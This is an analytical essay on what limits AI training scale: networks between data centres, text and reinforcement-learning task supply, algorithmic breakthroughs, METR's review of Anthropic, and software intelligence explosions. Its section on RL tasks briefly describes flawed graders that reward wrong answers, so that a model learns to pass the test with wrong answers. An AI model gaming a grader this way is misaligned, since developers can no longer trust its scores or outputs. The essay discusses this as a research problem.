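Developers can avoid the power limits of one location by dividing a training run among several data centres. Google reportedly did this for Gemini Ultra, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster.

Ordinary data parallelism works over long distances if the connections are good enough. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI imagined American data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and combining the gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could still complete 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, that would allow about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

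The volume of data is a bigger problem than the distance. With 8-bit numbers, the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model would take 5 seconds per step to pass through one large network switch, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can solve this by installing more switches and fibre, at a modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, enough for training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

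DiLoCo, a training method introduced by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, reduces the amount of data sent between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then exchange the total change in their parameters, and a second optimiser applies the average of those changes to the shared model. If the sites exchange changes every 500 steps, a five-second exchange adds an average of a hundredth of a second per step. In the original experiments, a model trained this way on eight groups of chips performed about as well as one trained the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication.

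A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the parameters in portions while training continues, so the connections never have to carry the whole model at once. Google researchers also tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion parameters. Its results improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, and it could use larger batches, which would help with delays inside a cluster too.

The company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with chips on three continents. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eight-thousandth of Grok 4's total. The published tests are encouraging but far too small to show that a frontier run could use the method without any loss. For companies that can afford enough fibre, the method is more a way to save money than a necessity.

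### The supply of text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates. Collections that have already been compiled hold about 100 trillion, and including private data could bring the total to 3,000 trillion. By comparison, Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens in 2026. The web's text should grow by about half by 2030, far more slowly than training compute.

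At 20 tokens per parameter, *D* tokens are enough for a run of 6 × (*D* ÷ 20) × *D*, or 0.3*D*², FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web contains. Much of the web is also poor training material. FineWeb, a public dataset, excludes about 85 per cent of the tokens collected for it. The size of the largest possible run thus depends on how selective a developer is and on whether the model can learn from the same text several times.

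| Text used | One pass | Four passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| The best 20 per cent | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Recent models are trained on far more text than this ratio suggests. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. If a developer kept that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would be enough only for training runs of up to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Larger runs could add parameters instead of tokens, but the resulting models would be more expensive to run.

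Repeating text works well for a few passes. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models for "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (2023), with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. Up to four passes, repeated text was almost as useful as new text. They fitted a formula in which *U* unique tokens, repeated *R* times after the first pass, are worth

*U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4))]

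new tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes 10.6 times. Even unlimited repetition would be worth only 16.4 times. The four-pass column above is therefore slightly too generous.

A model that sees the same text many times can start to memorise it. In "Pre-training under infinite compute" (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how to get the most from a fixed amount of text when compute is plentiful. With 200 million tokens, they found that the best weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation, was about 30 times the usual value. At that value, larger models kept improving instead of overfitting. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. By extrapolating to a large number of very large models, the researchers estimated that the combined method would need 5.17 times less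 text than the standard approach. They also trained one small model to imitate the group, which kept most of the benefit of averaging.

The compute that a given body of text can support grows with the square of its effective size, so a fivefold saving would allow about 25 times the compute if it held at frontier scale. However, the experiment used about a hundred-thousandth of the text in a modern training run. The changes are simple, so if they work on larger datasets, developers could adopt them without a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer.

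### Video and synthetic data

Images and video could also add to the supply of training data. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At Epoch AI's guess of 22 tokens for each image or second of video, they would add about 400 trillion tokens. Counting all types of data and allowing for uncertainty about quality and repetition, Epoch AI estimated that the supply could support training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Most of the extra data helps only if training on video makes models better at tasks such as writing and programming, and little research has examined whether it does.

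AI models can also write new training text. This works best when a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, because the developer can generate many attempts and keep the good ones. Epoch AI estimated that training a model entirely on the output of a smaller one would roughly double the compute for the run. In its example, the new model gets ten times the training compute of the old one and therefore has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The old model reasons step by step, which raises the quality of its text to the new model's level but takes ten times as much compute per token. Generating a token then takes 2 × 10, or 20, FLOP per parameter of the old model, and training the new model on it takes 6 × 3.2, or about 19.

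The calculation assumes that the text is good enough. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes human writing. It also judges that limits on the amount and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. If a model's errors pass the developer's checks, the next model learns them, and generating more text does not help. Synthetic data can extend the supply where answers are easy to check, but for other subjects developers still need a better way to recognise good work.

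### Tasks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning faces a similar shortage. Each task needs an environment (the software the model works in) and a grader that sets the reward. Redwood Research wrote in May 2025 that the number of useful environments was limiting the growth of reinforcement learning, although AI companies were adding them quickly.

Large runs need a very large number of tasks. With a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, sixteen attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, take about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP could include 17 billion such groups of attempts. Even if the model made ten groups of attempts at every problem, the developer would need 1.7 billion problems of suitable difficulty. Longer tasks use more compute per attempt, so fewer are needed. At a million tokens per attempt, 17 million problems would be enough, but problems that long are much harder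 to write and grade.

AI companies can buy some of the training tasks and demonstrations they need. According to Forethought, the startup Mechanize builds tasks from existing software, Scale AI has moved from ordinary crowd workers to credentialed experts, and OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce financial models as demonstrations. Human labour will limit growth if people have to make most tasks by hand, but the supply can grow with compute if AI systems can produce good tasks themselves. Redwood Research did not know which was closer to the truth for models such as o3.

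The tasks must also cover the right skills. Forethought judges that training a model on one kind of work through reinforcement learning still gives only limited improvement on other kinds, so a developer may need separate tasks for many parts of a job. There are plenty of coding problems but few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run.

Unreliable graders are another obstacle, and they do more damage on harder tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, and a flawed test also accepts 2 per cent of the wrong attempts. Two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are then wrong, and training makes the model better at passing the test with wrong answers. If the model solved the problem in half of its attempts, only about 2 per cent of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

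More money can pay for better tests and more experts, at least while experts are better than the models. Once models surpass the experts, developers can no longer copy tasks from existing human work. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. This argument is most convincing for fields such as mathematics. It is less convincing for tasks such as long-term business planning, where a plan may take years to prove right or wrong and a larger budget does little to shorten the wait.

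### The limits side by side

| Limit | Estimated date or size | What would relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One run's share goes from 5% to 100% of world capacity in 4.6 years if compute grows 4.8-fold and chips 2.5-fold a year | More packaging and memory production, then new chip factories |
| Power | About 6 gigawatts for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | New power plants, on-site generation, runs across several sites |
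| Finance | Spending near $1 trillion a year in 2026; would have to more than double annually once frontier developers use most of the world's chips | Much higher revenue from AI |
| Lead times | About one more year for each tenfold increase in investment | Faster construction, or investors who commit before they see returns |
| Run length | About 9 months, around 2027 | More chips per run; adding new chips partway through |
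| Data movement | Utilisation drops at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months | Faster networks, larger batches, models with fewer layers |
| Minimum delays | No three-month run beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | Shorter delays, larger batches, models with fewer layers |
| Links between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP with the connections expected by 2030 | More fibre and switches; DiLoCo and similar methods |
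| Text | From 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (best fifth of the web, one pass) to 1.2 × 10³⁰ (all of it, four passes) at 20 tokens per parameter | Data-efficient training, video, synthetic data |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | No good estimate; already a constraint in 2025 | Paid experts, automatically generated tasks, more reliable graders |

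## Can new breakthroughs arrive in time if compute growth slows?

If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold, the gap between the largest runs and the old trend would widen by a factor of 1.92 every year. After five years, the largest runs would be 26 times smaller than the trend implies. To keep models improving at the old pace, developers would need to make up the difference with algorithmic efficiency gains beyond those they already make. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, and developers would need an additional advance of that size about every three years.

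Redwood Research counts perhaps only two breakthroughs in the last 20 years that massively broke the trend of AI progress: deep learning at scale, starting with AlexNet, and, less certainly, large-scale generative pretraining, starting with OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. Redwood also argues that even the ordinary trend requires a steady supply of promising new ideas, and that the field has kept up this supply because research effort has grown exponentially. That effort includes compute for experiments, so slower compute growth could reduce the supply of ideas just when developers need more of them.

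### Does progress depend on new ideas?

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that slower compute growth would reduce progress both directly and because scale-dependent methods would gain less. In the earlier example, a new method's advantage grows as the cube root of compute. Slowing compute growth from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year would then cut the growth of effective compute, measured against the old method, from 7.4-fold to 3.4-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, the method's advantage would stop growing too.

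With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency has doubled about every 13 months, but Forethought points out that nearly all of this gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Without another improvement of that size, the doubling time would be much longer.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-invented AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, made a broader case for new ideas in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, this time with big computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, because models still generalise far worse than people.

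Stanford University's AI100 project, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the 12-person panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks that high-quality data is running short and that frontier models have become too expensive. The panel expects future gains to come more from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

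Neither forecast implies that progress is about to stop. Developers already know how to give models more time to reason, so that part of the panel's forecast requires no breakthrough. The pretraining losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell faster in 2026 than in the years before Sutskever's interview. This suggests that pretraining was not exhausted, although larger runs and better methods may both have contributed.

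Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI is more optimistic about pretraining and has suggested that a burst of advances could come as soon as 2027. On this view, AI systems can do much of the research, so the number of human researchers no longer limits the supply of ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and thinks that a naive extrapolation of recent progress puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away.

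These positions differ mainly over how much compute it takes to find a good idea. AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips if small experiments are enough, but more researchers would help much less if the value of the best ideas is apparent only in very large runs.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that these models or their predecessors used and, for each one, added up the FLOP of all the experiments in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The table shows six of these innovations.

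| Innovation | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | negligible | 50,000 |

The experiments used to develop the transformer took about a millionth of the compute that Meta later used to train Llama 3.1 405B. They also took less than a third as much compute as those used to develop RMSNorm, which saves only about 9 per cent of training compute. In this small sample, the compute used to develop an idea is a poor predictor of its value.

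A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP. Most of these speed up a calculation without changing its result, so their inventors did not have to train a model to check that it still learned well. Some inventors still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO's developers, for example, used hardware about as fast as 50 Nvidia H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. If each project had been limited to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, about half of the published experiments would still have been possible. A cap of eight H100s gives roughly the same result. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

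A slowdown in compute growth is milder than a cap, because developers keep all the chips they have. The experiments behind algorithmic innovations have been getting larger, but more slowly than frontier training runs. Excluding projects that used almost no compute, compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). That matches the recent growth in chip sales, so experiments could keep growing at this rate without using a larger share of the world's compute.

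The study counts only what researchers published, which is the main reason for caution. If one idea in twenty works and each takes the same compute to test, finding a good one takes twenty times as much compute as the successful paper reports. Barnett also leaves out later work that confirmed an innovation at large scale. However, researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner, which would reduce the compute they need.

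The count also gives the transformer and RMSNorm equal weight, so keeping half of the innovations could mean keeping almost all of the total gain or very little of it. And it covers only past innovations. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses a significant amount of compute will need 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's total training compute. Barnett expects a cap at that level might then slow progress.

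### Ideas that look weak in small tests

Experiments that use little compute are useful only if they can reveal good ideas. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the history of language models and found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. They explain that some methods do little at small scale or even make results worse.

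One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory by having all the heads in an attention layer share the same keys and values. Researchers tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and its benefits were not obvious, but it became important as models grew. It is not an ideal example, because it mostly makes finished models cheaper to run, which a test that measured only training loss would miss at any scale.

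Josephson's team also tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5, while multi-query attention gave none in training. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain to advances that depend on large amounts of compute. But the team tested only one model size, so it did not measure how the gains changed with scale. Nearly all the advances it classed as compute-dependent are the transformer or derived from it, so the pattern rests largely on one invention.

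Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Suppose a new method breaks even with the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and its advantage grows as the cube root of compute.

| Compute used with the new method | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.22 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.46 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 4.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 22 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 |

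A researcher who tested the method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would probably abandon it, since at that scale it needs more than four times as much compute as the old one. A second test at 10¹⁹ FLOP would show that the disadvantage had halved. If that trend continued, the method would break even at about 10²⁰ FLOP. Two small experiments can therefore suggest a large gain at greater scale, even though the new method needs more compute in both.

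Many bad ideas also seem to improve with scale. If a researcher tunes a new method poorly in the smallest run, its disadvantage will shrink in the next one, regardless of its value at the frontier. Poor tuning of small models misled Kaplan's team in this way. Developers need judgement as well as compute to choose which of many ambiguous trends deserve a larger test.

Josephson replied to Davidson that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent advances without a full training run. If experiments of that size are enough, a company that already owns a large cluster can keep making discoveries after its compute stops growing, while a university group with eight chips may miss them.

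The transformer supports Davidson's side, because researchers could see that it was promising without a frontier training run. It beat the best translation systems in experiments on eight chips, and Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already several times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

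According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
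| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later rise look steeper, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change in pace.

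METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but is very uncertain about this figure. It thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says it did this to keep its confidential information from speeding up competitors. The redactions cover the details of the non-AI factors and the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how research would fare if compute grew more slowly. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

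In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

If compute growth did not speed up, a doubling of the index's pace would imply much faster efficiency gains. Suppose the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency normally improves threefold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 13.5², or about 180-fold, a year, so efficiency would have to improve about 40-fold. Better pretraining alone is unlikely to explain such an increase. Either the stages after pretraining contributed a great deal, or the index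 does not track effective compute so closely.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Reinforcement learning could explain much of the acceleration without help from AI researchers. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models caused this first acceleration. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

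The frontier isn't moving at four times its original pace, as it might be if AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration. Each company seems to have sped up once, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply started large-scale reinforcement learning later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration that year.

However, reinforcement learning doesn't fit the timing of the acceleration METR measured well, because it had apparently already raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in February 2025, months earlier. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026. A combination of causes seems more likely than a single cause.

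Future data should make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising at a steady rate, then slow as the method's returns diminish. If AI is speeding up the research, the rate should keep increasing as the models improve, and other companies with similar tools should see the same acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI is helping but argues that compute for experiments deserves much of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

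software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55 per cent of the increase. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent would give AI labour 44 per cent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, though that estimate depends on an assumption about how much Anthropic increased its research compute.

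The same formula gives a rough idea of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Ten times as much labour would make progress 3.5 times as fast if research compute stayed the same, and ten times as fast if research compute also grew tenfold. More AI researchers would still help, but much less than if compute grew with them.

METR's findings are evidence against the most extreme view of this bottleneck. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although the growth of its training compute did not speed up. Extra research labour can evidently help, then, without faster compute growth. Davidson considers a milder bottleneck more plausible, one that limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. A doubling is too small to test that. It also doesn't show how research would go with constant compute, because Anthropic's training compute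 kept growing.

### Algorithms that AI has already found

AI has made fundamental discoveries about algorithms in other fields. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core of the new algorithm with no human input. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for years, so AI can find algorithms that experts have missed.

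Unlike mathematical results, new training methods have to be tested by experiment. A proof about 3-SAT holds for inputs of every size, and a computer can check it step by step. OpenAI's refutation came with such a proof, as Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. No known proof can show that a new architecture will beat the transformer at 10²⁶ FLOP, so researchers have to train models and extrapolate, which takes compute and time. Even if an AI could generate a thousand promising architectures in a day, it would still have to decide which ones to test.

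The difference is smaller for methods that leave the result of a calculation unchanged. An AI that writes a faster version of attention can check within minutes that the output is correct and measure the time saved. FlashAttention was an advance of this kind. AI may therefore quickly improve how efficiently chips are used before it has much effect on how much models learn from each FLOP. To show that AI could find the next transformer, a developer would need an AI-proposed training method that beat human designs at several scales.

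### Estimating the returns to research

Several models of AI progress cover the case where AI does all the research while the stock of chips stays the same. The outcome depends on a number called *r*, which measures how much algorithmic efficiency improves as research effort increases. Suppose that doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI research. If *r* is 1.5, doubling all the research done so far raises efficiency by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8. Doubling the total again requires twice as much research, but the AI systems now do 2.8 times as much per month, so it takes only 71 per cent as long. Each further doubling is faster than the last. If *r* is 0.7, efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.6, and the next doubling takes 23 per cent longer.

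The threshold is therefore at *r* = 1. Above it, progress accelerates even though the number of chips stays constant, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. Below it, progress gradually slows. A common way to estimate *r* from past data is

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how scale-dependent advances can make this estimate too high. For example, a method might have a gain of 1.1 at the scale where researchers discover it, and a gain of 4 after training compute grows a thousandfold. Someone who later enters 4 in the formula would credit the researchers with an improvement that came largely from more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, the gain would have stayed at 1.1.

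The size of the error depends on how developers measure their progress. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It can compare the two years' algorithms using either the old or the new amount of compute. All the figures in the table are invented. The first three rows follow Davidson's example, and the last also assumes that research inputs grew 2.7-fold.

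| | At 2026 compute | At 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute that 2025 algorithms would need for the same result | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Estimated *r* | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains come from comparing algorithms at the new amount of compute. To estimate *r*, a company should compare them at the old amount, because its new algorithms would get no extra compute in a software intelligence explosion.

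Davidson nevertheless expects the bias to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Each new set of algorithms soon becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so later growth in its advantage doesn't count as new progress. If training compute triples every year, it grows only 1.3-fold in three months. Over that interval, a method whose advantage grows as the cube root of compute would look about 10 per cent better than it should. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, its advantage would grow tenfold.

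Even a small bias could matter if the true value is near the threshold, as the last row of the table shows. Frequent measurement also removes only part of the effect of growing compute. It keeps a method's later gains out of the estimate, but researchers still discovered each new method at a larger scale than the one before. If compute stayed constant, they would no longer have increasing scale to help them find new methods. Davidson wants AI companies to publish comparisons at both the old and the new amounts of compute, which would show how large the bias is.

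In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought is more cautious about the direction of the effect. It thinks scale dependence could count for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions. Growing compute produced much of the past improvement, which suggests that research with constant compute would be slower than the historical record implies. But if every scale has its own useful algorithms, the past may also be a poor guide to what remains to be found. An AI research effort that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might find many methods that do not work at 10²⁷.

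The uncertainty is greatest for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scale, since a weak model rarely produces a correct answer to reward. But nobody has measured its compute-equivalent gain across a wide range of scales. This would be hard to do because the result also depends on the earlier stages of training, and there is no agreed test of how well the learned skills carry over to new kinds of tasks.

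Forethought also expects a cap on the size of training runs to hold back AI capabilities more than earlier estimates implied, because scale-dependent methods would stop gaining in value. This is compatible with Barnett's conclusion, since researchers under a strict cap might still invent half or more of the same methods but would get much less out of the best ones. If compute keeps growing, even slowly, those methods also become easier to discover. Forethought estimates that a transformer first invented in 2026 and built badly might still have a hundredfold advantage over the LSTM, which would be too large to overlook.
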